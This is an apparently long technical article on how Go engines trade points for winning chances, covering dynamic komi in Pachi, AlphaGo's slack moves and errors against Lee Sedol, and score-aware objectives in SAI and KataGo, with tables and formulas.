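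Late in the game, one point of komi can turn nearly every playout from a win into a loss, and the rule would then switch back and forth between two values. To prevent this, Baudiš added a ratchet. If a positive komi pushed the win rate below 45%, the program recorded that komi and afterwards gave fewer points than that. The best version kept this limit for the rest of the game. As a result, once the program had lost its advantage, it could give itself points but could no longer give any to the opponent, an effect Baudiš found curious.

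Giving a losing program more than 30 points did not help, and Baudiš warned that with 100 the search would no longer reflect the real position. The program stopped giving itself points when the game was about 95% complete, so that it could resign if its position was hopeless.

Under this rule the program kept the win rate almost constant, so the win rate no longer indicated who was ahead. The komi gave a rough estimate of the margin instead.

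### The Pachi tests

Baudiš tested the rules on the 19×19 board against unmodified Pachi and against GNU Go, a conventional program that does not maximise its chance of winning. The table gives the results of even games.

| Version of Pachi | Opponent | Minutes per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | GNU Go | 3.6 | 27.3% ± 3.2% |
| Score-based | GNU Go | 3.6 | 26.3% ± 2.0% |
| Value-based | GNU Go | 3.6 | 29.0% ± 2.6% |
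| Score-based | Unmodified Pachi | 3.6 | 46.0% ± 2.0% |
| Score-based | Value-based Pachi | 3.6 | 43.4% ± 1.8% |
| Value-based | Unmodified Pachi | 3.6 | 54.2% ± 3.4% |
| Value-based | Unmodified Pachi | 10 | 55.6% ± 2.2% |
| Value-based | Unmodified Pachi | 20 | 59.4% ± 3.2% |
| Value-based | Unmodified Pachi | 30 | 58.3% ± 3.4% |

Against its unmodified version, Pachi played worse with the score-based rule and better with the value-based rule. Baudiš concluded that the benefit of the value-based rule grew with thinking time, but the figures only weakly support a rise between 3.6 and 20 minutes and show no further rise at 30.

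Against GNU Go, the value-based rule gained 1.7 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Based on his many other tests, Baudiš believed the improvement was small but real. But he warned that matches between two versions of the same program often exaggerate differences, and all the clear gains in even games come from such matches. Pachi's developers later had scaling problems with the value-based rule and switched to an adaptive version of the linear one.

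The gains were clearer in handicap games against GNU Go. Both the linear and the value-based rule helped when Pachi took Black and received up to six stones, but only the value-based rule helped when it played White and gave the stones. This fits the patient style that Baudiš recommends for the player who gives a handicap, which the linear rule's fixed schedule evidently was not enough to produce.

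Even with dynamic komi, Pachi made poor use of its extra stones. GNU Go at its weakest practical setting did better than Pachi with the same handicap against full-strength GNU Go. Baudiš cautioned that the comparison may be distorted because GNU Go was playing a version of itself. In 2011 a version of Pachi running on many machines beat the professional Zhou Junxun with seven handicap stones, but one game isn't enough to tell how much the komi rule contributed.

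### Objections to a false komi

Go players had long suggested dynamic komi before Baudiš tested it, but most programmers were sceptical. They objected that a false komi puts errors into the search tree, and that nobody knew how to control those errors rigorously. A contributor to the computer-go mailing list who signed himself Stefan put the main objection more simply, saying that dynamic komi ignores the true goal of winning by half a point.

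A false komi can make the program reject a good safety trade. In the normal model from the first section, a leader ten points ahead gives up four points to settle the board. With a false komi of ten, the program instead maximises its chance of winning by more than ten points, which that move greatly reduces.

A losing program can make the opposite mistake. If it gives itself ten points, the sound gamble from the same model appears to lower its chances from 50% to 37%, so it declines the gamble and loses by a modest margin. Early in a handicap game this may do no harm, since the weaker player will probably make more mistakes, but near the end that player may not make any more.

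Stefan proposed using komi only to break ties. The program would first search normally. If the two best moves were too close to separate, it would search again with some komi, but only among the moves that had nearly tied. It would repeat this with more komi until one move stood out. This protects any safety trade whose benefit is large enough to measure. It would not prevent empty threats, because an empty threat often scores higher than the sensible moves instead of tying with them. In the example above, the threat averages almost 4% and the sensible moves 2%, so the first search would already have excluded the sensible moves.

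Baudiš answered the programmers with results showing that he could measure no harm from changing the komi during a search, even though one tree then contains values calculated with different komi, and that the program played better overall. In the *ICGA Journal*, Baudiš (2011) conjectured that the search tree is resilient to changes in the evaluation during a search.

This answers the worry about mixed values better than the worry about the wrong goal. A program can win more games on average and still fail to make some safety trades it should have made. The tests could also have missed small effects, since Baudiš says it often takes several thousand games to tell two versions of a program apart. Other programmers had already developed similar methods independently. The Many Faces of Go used a version of the linear rule, and Hiroshi Yamashita reported good results with a score-based rule in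 his program Aya.

Ingo Althöfer, a mathematician at the University of Jena, welcomed the article in a short note (Althöfer, 2012). He praised its opening sentences, about too little signal and too much noise, as a concise description of the problem. He also added material on the history of the name and on dynamic komi adjusted by hand.

Elsewhere Althöfer credited dynamic komi with enabling Monte Carlo programs to deal with handicaps. In 1998 Martin Müller had given The Many Faces of Go 29 handicap stones and still won by six points. To test the Monte Carlo programs' progress, Althöfer offered 1,000 euros to the programmer of the first program to win at least three games out of five against the 1998 version at the same handicap. The offer expired at the end of 2020 without a winner, perhaps only because few people tried.

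By 2016 lightvector thought that dynamic komi and better move selection had reduced the problem without solving it. Programmers had begun to train neural networks to predict the moves of strong players. A search guided by such a network seldom explores the silliest threats, because strong players don't make them, but it still doesn't estimate which mistakes its opponent is likely to make.

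## AlphaGo's matches and self-play games, 2016 to 2017

AlphaGo, built by the London company DeepMind, combined networks of this kind with Monte Carlo tree search. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. It then beat Lee Sedol of South Korea 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie of China 3–0 in May 2017. Yet AlphaGo gave away points in games it was winning, and in its one loss to Lee it made threats that a club player could have answered.

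### How AlphaGo valued a position

Silver, Huang and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe the version that played Fan. Whenever the search reached a new position, AlphaGo valued it in two ways. The value network estimated the result directly. A fast, simple policy also played the game out to the end for both sides, and the program recorded the winner. It then combined the two:

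V = (1 − λ)v + λz.

Here v is the network's estimate and z is the result of the playout, both on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and λ is the weight given to the playout. DeepMind tried the network alone, the playouts alone and a mixture of the two. The version with equal weights did best, winning at least 95% of games against the other variants.

The value network and the playouts made different mistakes. The value network had learned from 30 million positions, each from a separate game that a policy network had played against itself, so it estimated who would win if that policy network played both sides from there. The playouts used a much weaker policy, which predicted a strong player's move 24% of the time, compared with 57% for the best policy network, but chose a move in two millionths of a second instead of three thousandths.

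To decide which move to try next, the search gave each move the score

Q + cP√N/(1 + n).

Q is the average of V over the playouts that used the move, and P is the move's prior, the probability that the policy network gives it. N is the number of playouts from the position, n is the number that used the move, and c is a constant. The policy network had learned from the games of strong amateurs, so the search began with moves they were likely to play and shifted towards moves that did well. AlphaGo then played the move with the most playouts. It resigned when it estimated its chance of winning at below 10%.

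AlphaGo did not use dynamic komi, and a win counted as +1 whatever the score.

### Points given away in won games

During the match with Lee, one of AlphaGo's developers illustrated its objective by saying that it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. On AlphaGo's scale, which runs from -1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, those options are worth 0.98 and 0.60.

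The example describes trading points for safety, but the same objective also allows arbitrary choices. Between two moves that both win 99% of the time, AlphaGo may play the one to which its policy network assigns a higher probability, regardless of how many points each would win by.

The best candidate for a move that traded points for safety is move 135 in the second game against Fan. AlphaGo could have captured some white stones in a corner, but played what may have been a safer way to win. The purpose of move 167 in game two against Lee was harder to see. It seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators called it a blatant mistake, but Lee resigned 44 moves later. An Younggil, a Korean 8-dan professional, suggested that a slack-looking move by AlphaGo might be better understood as a declaration of victory.

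Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said AlphaGo had been confident of winning from about the middle of that game. According to the American Go E-Journal, the professional commentators could not tell then who was ahead. His remark supports An's idea that AlphaGo rated the game as won, but it does not show whether move 167 made the win safer.

In *Mastering the Game of Go*, a lecture he gave before the last game of the match, Müller said that AlphaGo "relaxes" in game three after coming from behind, but keeps a safe lead. At move 148 of that game, it left a complicated ko fight to play elsewhere. (In a ko fight, the players repeatedly recapture a single stone and must make a threat somewhere else before each recapture.) An and his fellow commentator David Ormerod of the website Go Game Guru took this as another sign that AlphaGo was sure of winning.

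### Game four: a mistake made at 70%

AlphaGo played Black in game four. Lee took territory along the edges and in the corners, then staked the game on invading the large area AlphaGo was building in the centre. By move 76, commentators thought he was losing. With move 78 he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's. Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan professional, called the move brilliant in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), which also calls AlphaGo's reply a mistake.

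The wedge probably should not have worked. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016), opened on the day of the game, Uberdude reported that the commentators Myungwan Kim and Hajin Lee could not make the move succeed against correct answers. Solomon and Kirby agreed that AlphaGo had a stronger reply, directly below the wedge and one point to the right of the move it played. An had not seen that reply while watching the game. Solomon still thought the wedge was Lee's best move.

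Later engine analysis also suggests that Black could have held on. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) states that KataGo would keep a comfortable lead after move 78. This is a one-sentence note from a company promoting its game reviews, but it fits what the human players found. If it is right, AlphaGo made an error that turned a won game into a loss, and Lee's wedge was an excellent gamble, because even professionals had trouble finding the correct answer.

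AlphaGo's search had probably hardly considered the wedge before Lee played it. Uberdude recalled an interview in which Hassabis said that AlphaGo gave the move a probability of less than 1 in 10,000, and he guessed that the figure came from the policy network. Under the search formula, two replies that look equally good get playouts roughly in proportion to their priors, so a reply with a prior of 30% would get about 3,000 playouts for every one spent on the wedge.

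This can explain why AlphaGo allowed the wedge, but it doesn't fully explain move 79, because the stone was on the board by then and its low prior no longer mattered. Uberdude suggested that AlphaGo may have read the position less deeply than usual. The program kept the relevant part of its search tree from one move to the next, and an unexpected move left it little to reuse. A participant called yoyoma answered with a chart showing that AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on the reply. He doubted that more time would have helped, since the estimate stayed high for several more moves.

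Hall's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo* quotes Hassabis as tweeting during the game that the mistake came at move 79 and that AlphaGo realised it only around move 87. He then explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant only the value network's output. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that this output was about 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87".

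AlphaGo's estimate showed it clearly ahead at move 79, so the move was not a desperate one. The program took four more turns to detect the problem. Müller thought the position called for a compromise, while AlphaGo still played as if it could keep everything. He suggested that the search failed because White had many threats that worked only when all were combined. A search that examines each threat separately finds a refutation every time, and the number of combinations grows too quickly to check them all.

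### Game four: threats after the estimate fell

AlphaGo's play changed once its estimated chance of winning had dropped. Ormerod judged moves 87 to 101 typical of the mistakes that Monte Carlo programs make. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf, who develops the Go program SmartGo, cites moves 87 and 161 as threats that Lee could easily refute. Lee answered each one immediately on an adjacent point. Kierulf notes that such moves lose points or at least waste possibilities that might have been useful later.

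The game may not yet have been lost at move 87. According to the Go Game Guru commentary, Lee took the lead only by move 92, and An named AlphaGo's move 105 as the final losing move. If they are right, the poor moves from 87 onwards were practical errors that may have lost AlphaGo the game. By move 161, poor moves probably made little difference to the result.

The resignation also suggests that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances did not fall to zero at once. The program played on until Lee's move 180, and according to press reports, its resignation threshold in this match was 20%. If it applied that threshold throughout, its estimate must have stayed above 20% for more than ninety moves. Lightvector had found that Monte Carlo programs often played badly in an overlapping range, although they still had real chances.

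### Rival explanations

Kierulf blamed the poor threats on the averaging that had misled earlier Monte Carlo programs, in which a threat's estimated value rises when the simulated opponent ignores it. He thought the value network would rate AlphaGo's position as worse after the exchange, but that it could not override the playouts.

The playouts could lead AlphaGo to choose a move that the network rated lower. Suppose the network and the playouts both give a quiet move a 22% chance of winning. The network gives a threat 20%, but the playouts give it 30% because the weak playout policy often answers it badly. With equal weights, the threat scores 25%, so AlphaGo prefers it.

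However, Kierulf overstates the difference between the value network and the playouts. When the search tries a reply that ignores the threat, AlphaGo is better off in the resulting position, so the value network also rates that position highly. Both methods then contribute to the inflated average.

This part of the error also shrinks as the search continues. In AlphaGo's formula, the playouts spent on a clearly worse reply level off at about

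n = cP√N/d,

where d is the difference in value between the correct reply and the bad one. Assume that c = 5, the bad reply has a prior of 5% and d = 1. After 10,000 playouts, about 25 have followed the bad reply. They raise the threat's estimated chance of winning by only about an eighth of a percentage point.

So averaging over one ignored threat explains move 87 only if wasting the threat seemed to do almost no harm. This explanation is more convincing if the playouts also misjudged the position after the correct answer, or if the refutation took several exact moves.

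In the post that Hall quotes, Mile Gu, an assistant professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, argued that when every reasonable move has a low chance of winning, AlphaGo turns to moves that reverse the game unless the opponent replies on exactly the right point. This describes moves 87 and 161 well, but it leaves out that the right replies were easy to find. The policy network should have helped AlphaGo predict them, because it had learned from the games of strong amateurs, who usually answer obvious threats. The much weaker playout policy is a more likely source of the error.

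Neither account applies to move 79, when AlphaGo's estimate was still around 70%. Ormerod's explanation for that part of the game was that a Monte Carlo search prunes lines that seem unimportant and so can miss one that decides the game. AlphaGo's search didn't delete moves, but a very low prior had nearly the same effect. This could explain why AlphaGo missed the wedge, but it explains the mistake at 79 only if the search also neglected some of the moves that followed, which nobody outside DeepMind could check.

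A heavier loss was no worse for AlphaGo than a narrow one, but this justifies its late empty threats only if it had no better chance of winning. If Lee was not yet ahead at move 87, AlphaGo could still have played normally and waited for a mistake. The same reasoning better justifies Lee's move 78. He was losing and risked a heavier defeat to make a threat that was hard to answer.

DeepMind did not endorse any of these explanations in its statements at the time. Hassabis confirmed when the mistake happened and what the value network showed. In a tweet quoted by International Business Times UK's *Go world champion Lee Sedol scores first victory against Google's DeepMind AlphaGo*, he wrote that Lee had "pressured" AlphaGo into a mistake from which it could not recover, but he did not say how the search had gone wrong. A company statement in beSUCCESS said that such weaknesses were hard to find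 through internal tests alone.

As a remedy, Kierulf proposed that the search use minimax instead of averaging to value the opponent's choice to answer a threat or ignore it, arguing that this is a yes-or-no decision. He thought dynamic komi would not suit AlphaGo, because its value network had learned which side was winning but not by how many points.

### Game five: a dead group and an unchanged estimate

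In September 2016 DeepMind published detailed commentaries on the Lee match and on three games AlphaGo had played against itself shortly before the match. According to American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016), Fan Hui wrote them with the Chinese 9-dan professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. They include some of AlphaGo's estimates, so readers can compare how a move looked with how the program rated the game.

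In *Challenge Match*, Fan describes how AlphaGo, playing White in the last game against Lee, exchanged move 58 for Lee's 59 and so let one of its own groups die. Fan wondered whether this was another critical blunder, but he found in the data that the estimate had hardly changed. He concluded that AlphaGo was "not confused the way it had been in game 4".

The dead stones turned out to be useful because they changed the position on the left enough to spoil a refutation of White's next move, 60. AlphaGo's estimate was above 70% by move 68, then rose to 76% at move 80, 84% at move 90 and 92% at move 144. Fan still called the choice foolish for a player looking for the best move, and thought AlphaGo may have missed a chance to decide the game.

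The steady estimate is weaker evidence than Fan suggests. At move 79 of game four, the estimate also stayed high after a serious mistake. In game five, however, it kept rising afterwards and AlphaGo won. This doesn't prove that the sacrifice was sound, because Lee made mistakes too. Fan thinks Lee's unexpected gains on the left made him overconfident and contributed to his cautious move 79 in game five, which he probably regretted more than any other in the match.

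Hassabis said after the game that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake early on. In Google's match report, Redmond pointed to move 48, ten moves before the group died. He also said the game was close throughout and found it hard to tell who was ahead, although AlphaGo had estimated its chances of winning at above 80% for most of the game.

### Three odd moves in a self-play game

In self-play, the same program plays both sides, so neither side can exploit a human opponent's particular weaknesses. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan discusses a game in which each side had one to two minutes per move and three moves appeared to lose points.

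| Move | Fan's judgment | Estimate for the side that moved |
|---|---|---|
| White 126 | A definite loss of territory and a mistake | 44% after move 106, 47% after move 133 |
| White 136 | Seemed to lose points but served a purpose | 47% before, 65% by about move 142 |
| Black 153 | An absolute loss, probably from desperation | 35% before, 20% by move 168 |

White 126 cannot be a slack move, since White was slightly behind. The game was also not settled. White's estimated chance of winning was between 44% and 47%, so losing a few points should have reduced it noticeably. The published figures are too far apart to show whether the estimate dropped at that move. Fan suggests that AlphaGo may tend to choose clear positions, but he doesn't think this excuses the move.

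White 136 looked just as wasteful, and the three professionals would have recorded it as another lost point if they had not studied it further. After several hours of analysis, they found that it helped White connect two parts of its position in the centre. Zhou then discovered a reply that seemed to trap three white stones. They looked again and found that White could lose the stones and still come out ahead, because the remaining threats around them gained enough elsewhere.

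Black 153 resembles the threats in game four because it gained nothing and came just after Black's estimate had dropped sharply. But Fan's reference to desperation is a guess about the cause. He doesn't give AlphaGo's estimates for the alternative moves, which would show whether the search had overrated this one or found nothing better.

### Leads that shrink to half a point

Redmond observed that AlphaGo's lead could shrink to half a point without the result changing. Under Chinese rules, each player counts stones and surrounded points together. The board has 361 points, so if every point belongs to one player or the other, the difference between the two totals is odd. With a komi of 7.5, White can then win by 0.5, 2.5 or 4.5 points, and so on, and the next result below a half-point win is a loss by 1.5. If White has worked out the rest of the game exactly, a half-point lead is as safe as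 a much larger one.

AlphaGo's leads may have shrunk because it was trading points for safety, or because it was choosing arbitrarily among winning moves. If it was trading points for safety, the leads should have stopped shrinking at different sizes, depending on how much danger each position contained, and the program should have stopped giving up points when no danger was left. If it was choosing arbitrarily, it could have given up nearly all of its lead, like the earlier Monte Carlo programs, and very small wins would be common. Redmond's observation fits the second explanation better, at least for the last stage of a game, when few groups are still in danger.

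Small final margins alone would be weak evidence that AlphaGo gave up points to make a win safer. A side that falls far enough behind resigns, so the games that are played to a final count tend to be close. A lead that shrinks during the game is better evidence, but only comparing each move with its alternatives could show how many of the lost points were given up for safety.

Outsiders could not run AlphaGo to make that comparison. *SAI* (2019) reports a substitute experiment in which Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, played 200 games against a network from the SAI project. The SAI network used a version of the search that aimed for high scores. Two strong amateurs examined 40 games, apparently 20 wins by each program. Leela Zero won by an average of 6.3 points and SAI by 16.0. The amateurs found suboptimal moves by the winner in nine of Leela Zero's wins and two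 of SAI's.

Leela Zero nevertheless won more of the 200 games. This supports the view that a program can often give up points without losing the game, but it doesn't show that the lost points helped, because Leela Zero may have been stronger. The judges were also much weaker than a top program, and might have marked a move like White 136 as suboptimal.

AlphaGo won the first of its three games against Ke Jie, on 23 May 2017, by half a point. AlphaGo was White, so this was the smallest win the usual scoring allowed. The margin alone doesn't show that Ke came close to winning, because AlphaGo had no incentive to keep a larger lead.

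### AlphaGo Zero without random playouts

In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play. It evaluated each new position with its network alone and no longer played sample games to the end. The weak policy that chose moves in those games had been the simplest reason an easily answered threat could look promising. AlphaGo Zero still averaged the values of the positions it had searched, so bad replies could still raise a threat's rating.

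*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* describes another feature of the search that affects both habits. AlphaGo Zero treated an untried move as if it had a 50% chance of winning. Suppose the program is losing and its search finds a reply to a threat that gives the opponent a 95% chance of winning. The untried replies start at only 50%, so the search is unlikely to try them unless their priors are high, and it overestimates the threat less.

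The same rule makes it harder for a winning program to find the move that keeps the most points. If the first move it examines wins 95% of the time, an untried move starts so far behind that a better endgame move with a low prior may never get a playout. Leela Zero instead starts untried moves from the network's estimate for the current position and subtracts an amount that grows as the search covers more of the likely moves. These effects follow from the formulas, but the formulas don't show how large the effects are in real games.

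AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero dropped the playouts but kept the objective. The same paper lists both, along with the original AlphaGo, among programs that choose suboptimal moves when ahead and often win by small margins. It also notes that they trained with a fixed komi of 7.5 and had no information about the score difference.

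## Go engines that also count points, 2017 to 2026

An engine that earns the same reward for every win has no incentive to keep a large lead. From 2017 onwards, programmers tried several ways to add one without making Go engines lose more games. An engine can learn to predict the score, which improves its judgement of positions, and it can also prefer moves that win by more. Results for predicting the score often look like results for preferring larger wins, so the two have to be considered separately.

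### Rewarding the score itself

An engine that played perfectly could safely maximise its margin, because if any move wins, the move with the largest guaranteed margin also wins. This is no longer safe when an engine averages over continuations it has not worked out, as every MCTS engine does.

The risky move in the first section won a fifth of the time, but the chance can be much smaller. Suppose that the alternative to a certain half-point win is an attack that wins by 60 points with probability q and otherwise loses by 4.5. The attack has an average margin of

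60q − 4.5(1 − q) = 64.5q − 4.5,

which passes half a point as soon as q exceeds 7.8%. An engine that maximises its average margin therefore attacks with a 10% chance of winning. It is also very sensitive to errors in q. Overrating the attack's chances by one percentage point adds 0.645 points to its value, more than the whole margin of the safe win.

When it is behind, the same engine is too timid. It would turn down the first section's gamble, which lowers the average margin.

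Pasqualini and colleagues' 9×9 engine, which was trained on the score and lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, is a direct test of this. After every 2,000 self-play games, the researchers matched the new network against the best one so far and promoted it only if it won at least 55% of 400 games. Selection therefore still favoured winning, although training favoured points. They stopped after 1.4 million games, when 40 rounds in a row had passed without a promotion.

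The engine then played four networks from the SAI project, which learn from wins and losses. SAI's rating scale starts at zero for random play.

| Rating of the SAI network | Games won by the score-trained engine |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 98.5% |
| 2500 | 92.5% |
| 3000 | 48.0% |
| 3500 | 15.5% |

SAI went well past 3500 with a similar number of games and a network that was no larger, so a lack of data or a small network probably doesn't explain the gap. But this was a single training run, and some of the engine's faults don't follow from its objective. For example, it seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better result, although an engine that maximises points should make sacrifices that gain points overall. It beat the amateur only once, in one of the five games where it used 20,000 playouts per move instead of 400.

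### Many komi values at once

*Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a value network that still estimates Black's chance of winning, but with 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. If Black ends a training game three points ahead on the board, the game counts as a win for Black at every komi below three and a loss at every komi above, so one game trains all 41 outputs. The self-play games had to continue until every point on the board had an owner, because a game that stops once the winner is clear has no exact margin.

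The outputs show how the win probability depends on points. In one position, the network gave Black 68% with a komi of 0.5, 34% with 7.5 and 20% with 12.5. The komi at which the estimate crosses 50% gives the expected margin on the board, here a five-point lead for Black. Black finished three points ahead. Near the end of human games, this method came within seven points of the final margin about 92% of the time but matched it exactly only 32% of the time.

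A program using this network won 67.6% of 500 games against the same program with an ordinary value network. That version also predicted who would own each point of the board. With the 41 outputs alone, it won 60.4%, and a network that predicted ownership but handled only one komi was about equally strong. These matches tested how well the networks judged positions, not whether it helps to prefer larger wins.

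For handicap games, Wu and colleagues used the outputs to set a dynamic komi. Before each move, the program looked up the komi that would bring its win rate to between 45% and 55%, then moved the current komi part of the way towards that value, going less far as the game went on. It played 250 games at each handicap against an older version of itself, which received the handicap stones.

| Handicap | Wins with the real komi | Wins with dynamic komi |
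|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 83.2% |
| 1 stone | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 stones | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| 3 stones | 30.4% | 41.6% |
| 4 stones | 10.8% | 18.4% |

The gain in even games is well within the margin of error, but the gains with three and four handicap stones are hard to attribute to chance. The value-based rule that had worked best in Pachi did not help here. It changes the komi by one point at a time, which was too slow for a network whose estimates change sharply with each point.

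Training a network for several komi values also protects against a simpler mistake, misjudging who is winning a very close game. White's half-point win under a komi of 7.5 is a half-point loss under 6.5. Most programs of 2017 used networks trained for 7.5 in games with either komi, because the difference rarely mattered. Wu and colleagues cite a game where it did matter, a loss by DeepZenGo, a successor of Zen, to the Chinese professional Mi Yuting.

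### A limit on the price of points

In 2017, a Go player called uPWarrior suggested a simpler rule in the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, where Spight and Novack also posted. The engine would use one network to estimate the chance of winning and another to estimate the margin. If the two networks ranked different moves first, the engine would play the one with the larger margin, as long as this lowered the win probability by less than a small threshold. He gave 0.01% as an example.

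The rule would stop most arbitrary choices. If the engine rates ten moves at 99.99%, it picks the one that keeps the most points. The engine would still trade points for safety when the trade is valuable. The trade in the first section gained about two percentage points of win probability, far above the threshold. Unlike Stefan's proposal to break ties with a false komi, the rule needs no second search.

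The threshold is hard to choose. An engine can give up some win probability on every move, so a threshold of 0.01 percentage points could lower its chance of winning by up to one percentage point over 100 moves. The estimates also have to be accurate enough to distinguish such small differences. With 1,600 playouts that each end in a win or a loss, the standard error at a 99% win rate is about 0.25 percentage points, or 25 times the threshold. uPWarrior thought one might derive the right threshold from the uncertainty of the estimates. He also argued, without testing the rule, that the extra points could be worth more than the win probability given up for them because they also protect against misjudgements.

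In the same thread, a player called mitsun proposed rewarding a five-point win somewhat more than a one-point win, while keeping the reward for any win far above that for any loss. KataGo later used a reward of this general form.

Its creator, David Wu, also posted in the thread, as lightvector, and explained why programmers had done so little about slack moves. Such a move loses a game only if the engine has also misjudged the position. Correcting the misjudgement also saves the game, and it makes the engine stronger everywhere else. This is a good argument about how programmers should use their time, but it doesn't help people who want to learn endgame play from an engine or want it to play handicap games.

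### SAI: averaging over fictitious bonus points

SAI needs only two numbers to describe what the 41 outputs describe. According to *SAI*, the network estimates the chance of winning for the player to move as

P(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(α + k + x))).

Here α is the player's expected lead on the board, k is the komi (positive for White and negative for Black), and x is the number of fictitious bonus points. The number β measures how much one more point matters. It is small early in the game, when much can still change, and large near the end, when a single point can turn a certain loss into a certain win.

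To choose a move, SAI first finds the bonus that would bring its estimate part or all of the way to 50%. A parameter λ sets how far the estimate moves, from no bonus at 0 to an even game at 1. The bonus is negative if the engine is ahead. SAI then values each position in its search by averaging P over all bonuses between zero and the one it found.

Suppose that β and λ are both 1 and the engine leads by ten points. If it plays a slack move that gives up three points, its plain chance of winning falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Its average chance over bonuses from 0 to −10 falls from 93% to 70%, which the search can easily detect. The average also includes the real game, with no bonus, which would be left out if the engine used only a false komi of ten. A second parameter, μ, moves the other end of the range away from zero. When λ and μ are both 1, SAI uses only the bonus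 that makes the game look even, and tries to win every point.

SAI sets the range once, at the position where it has to move, and keeps it for the whole search. The first *SAI* paper points out that if the engine chose a new range at every position, it would give itself bonus points after a blunder, which would hide part of the damage.

The 2019 experiments on the 9×9 board show the trade-off in playing for extra points. The table gives averages for three strong SAI networks. These networks played White against a much weaker SAI network, which was still stronger than a strong amateur, and Black against copies of themselves with the plain objective.

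| Setting | White against the weak network | Average winning margin | Black against an equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain objective | 97.2% won | 7.5 | 30.0% won |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 96.5% | 16.6 | 11.5% |
| The same, only when above 50% | 95.5% | 23.5 | 29.3% |
| λ = 1, μ = 0.5 | 85.2% | 28.9 | 0.5% |
| The same, only when above 50% | 90.7% | 36.2 | 26.8% |

Most of the drop in win rate against an equal opponent came from giving the engine bonus points while it was behind. Black starts slightly behind because the games used a komi of 7.5, and the fair komi was 7 by SAI's estimate. With bonus points, an engine playing Black overestimates its position and stops looking for the half point it needs. When the researchers turned on the averaging only above an estimated 50% chance of winning, Black won nearly as often as with the plain objective.

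The same adjusted objective can help against a weaker opponent. The weak network received two handicap stones, a huge advantage on such a small board, while the strong networks played White with a komi of 6.5. Two of the three strong networks won less than 5% of these games with the plain objective, but 12.0% and 22.5% with λ at 0.5. A player this far behind has to keep the game close until the opponent has made several mistakes, and an equal opponent makes too few for this approach to help.

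The evidence for this is limited. The third network, which had already done better, did not improve, and in the three other handicap settings the effect was inconsistent. Raising λ to 1 never helped further. The researchers suggested that SAI should go back to using its real chance of winning as soon as a mistake reopens the game, but they did not test this.

### A blind review of 40 games

The two strong amateurs mentioned in the AlphaGo section noticed fewer slack moves in SAI's wins than in Leela Zero's. Each program had played 200 games as White against the same weak SAI network, with SAI set to λ = 1 and μ = 0. Leela Zero won all of its games and SAI won 194. The researchers drew 20 wins by each at random, removed the names and shuffled the games.

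The amateurs, ranked 4 dan and 3 dan, judged the games independently. They found no suboptimal move by the winner in 18 of the 20 SAI games and in 11 of the 20 Leela Zero games. *SAI* reports p = 0.013 from a chi-squared test. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 0.03 for the same counts (calculated for this report).

The difference is therefore probably real, but it comes from only 40 games on a 9×9 board against a weak opponent. A weak opponent soon falls behind, so the winner has more chances to play slack moves than against an equal. The judges could also have missed subtle losses of points.

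The two programs also had different networks, so the review alone can't show that the averaging caused SAI's larger margins. In the earlier table, SAI's winning margin against the weak network averaged 7.5 points with the plain objective, close to the 6.3 the judges estimated for Leela Zero. With the averaging it was 16.6, close to the 16.0 they estimated for SAI. Most of the difference in margin therefore seems to come from the objective. SAI's six losses don't show that the averaging made it weaker, because the plain version lost about as often.

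SAI's match against the Korean amateur 7-dan Oh Chimin shows how many points an engine can give up when it plays only to win. SAI won an even game by 2.5 points, and its own evaluations suggested that it had played suboptimal moves from move 20 on. It then won two more games, giving Oh two extra points in one and four in the other.

### KataGo's exchange rate

KataGo adds a reward for points to the usual one for winning. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, its purpose is to make the engine more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games. If x is the final margin, a game is worth

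sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, b is the width of the board, c sets how much the score counts, and x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search. The arctangent rises steeply around x₀ and flattens on both sides, so a few likely points count for more than a small chance of a huge gain.

The exchange rate between points and winning chances follows from this. With the illustrative weight c = 0.5 on a 19×19 board, three points above the expected margin are worth

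0.5 × (2/π) × arctan(3/19) ≈ 0.050.

Moving from a certain loss to a certain win adds 2, so each percentage point of win probability is worth 0.02. Three points on the board are therefore worth about as much as 2.5 percentage points.

| Points above the expected margin | Equivalent in win probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 percentage points |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 19 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 17.9 |
| No limit | 25 |

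These figures assume that the final margin is certain. In practice, the network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the margin, and the search averages the score reward over the corresponding normal curve. Three extra points are then worth about 2.1 percentage points if the standard deviation is 10 points, and about 1.6 if it is 19. In the main training run, Wu gave the score reward a weight of 0.5 for the first two days and 0.4 afterwards. The lower weight reduces all these values by a fifth.

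Centring the curve on x₀ matters most in lopsided games. If the curve stayed centred on zero, an engine leading by 30 points would be on its flat part, and three more points would be worth only about 0.7 percentage points. Because KataGo moves the centre before every search, the next few points count about equally whatever the score. In the Monte Carlo section's example, the program leads by ten points, and a slack move that gives up three lowers its win probability by less than 0.1 percentage points. KataGo's score reward adds a penalty nearly thirty times as large.

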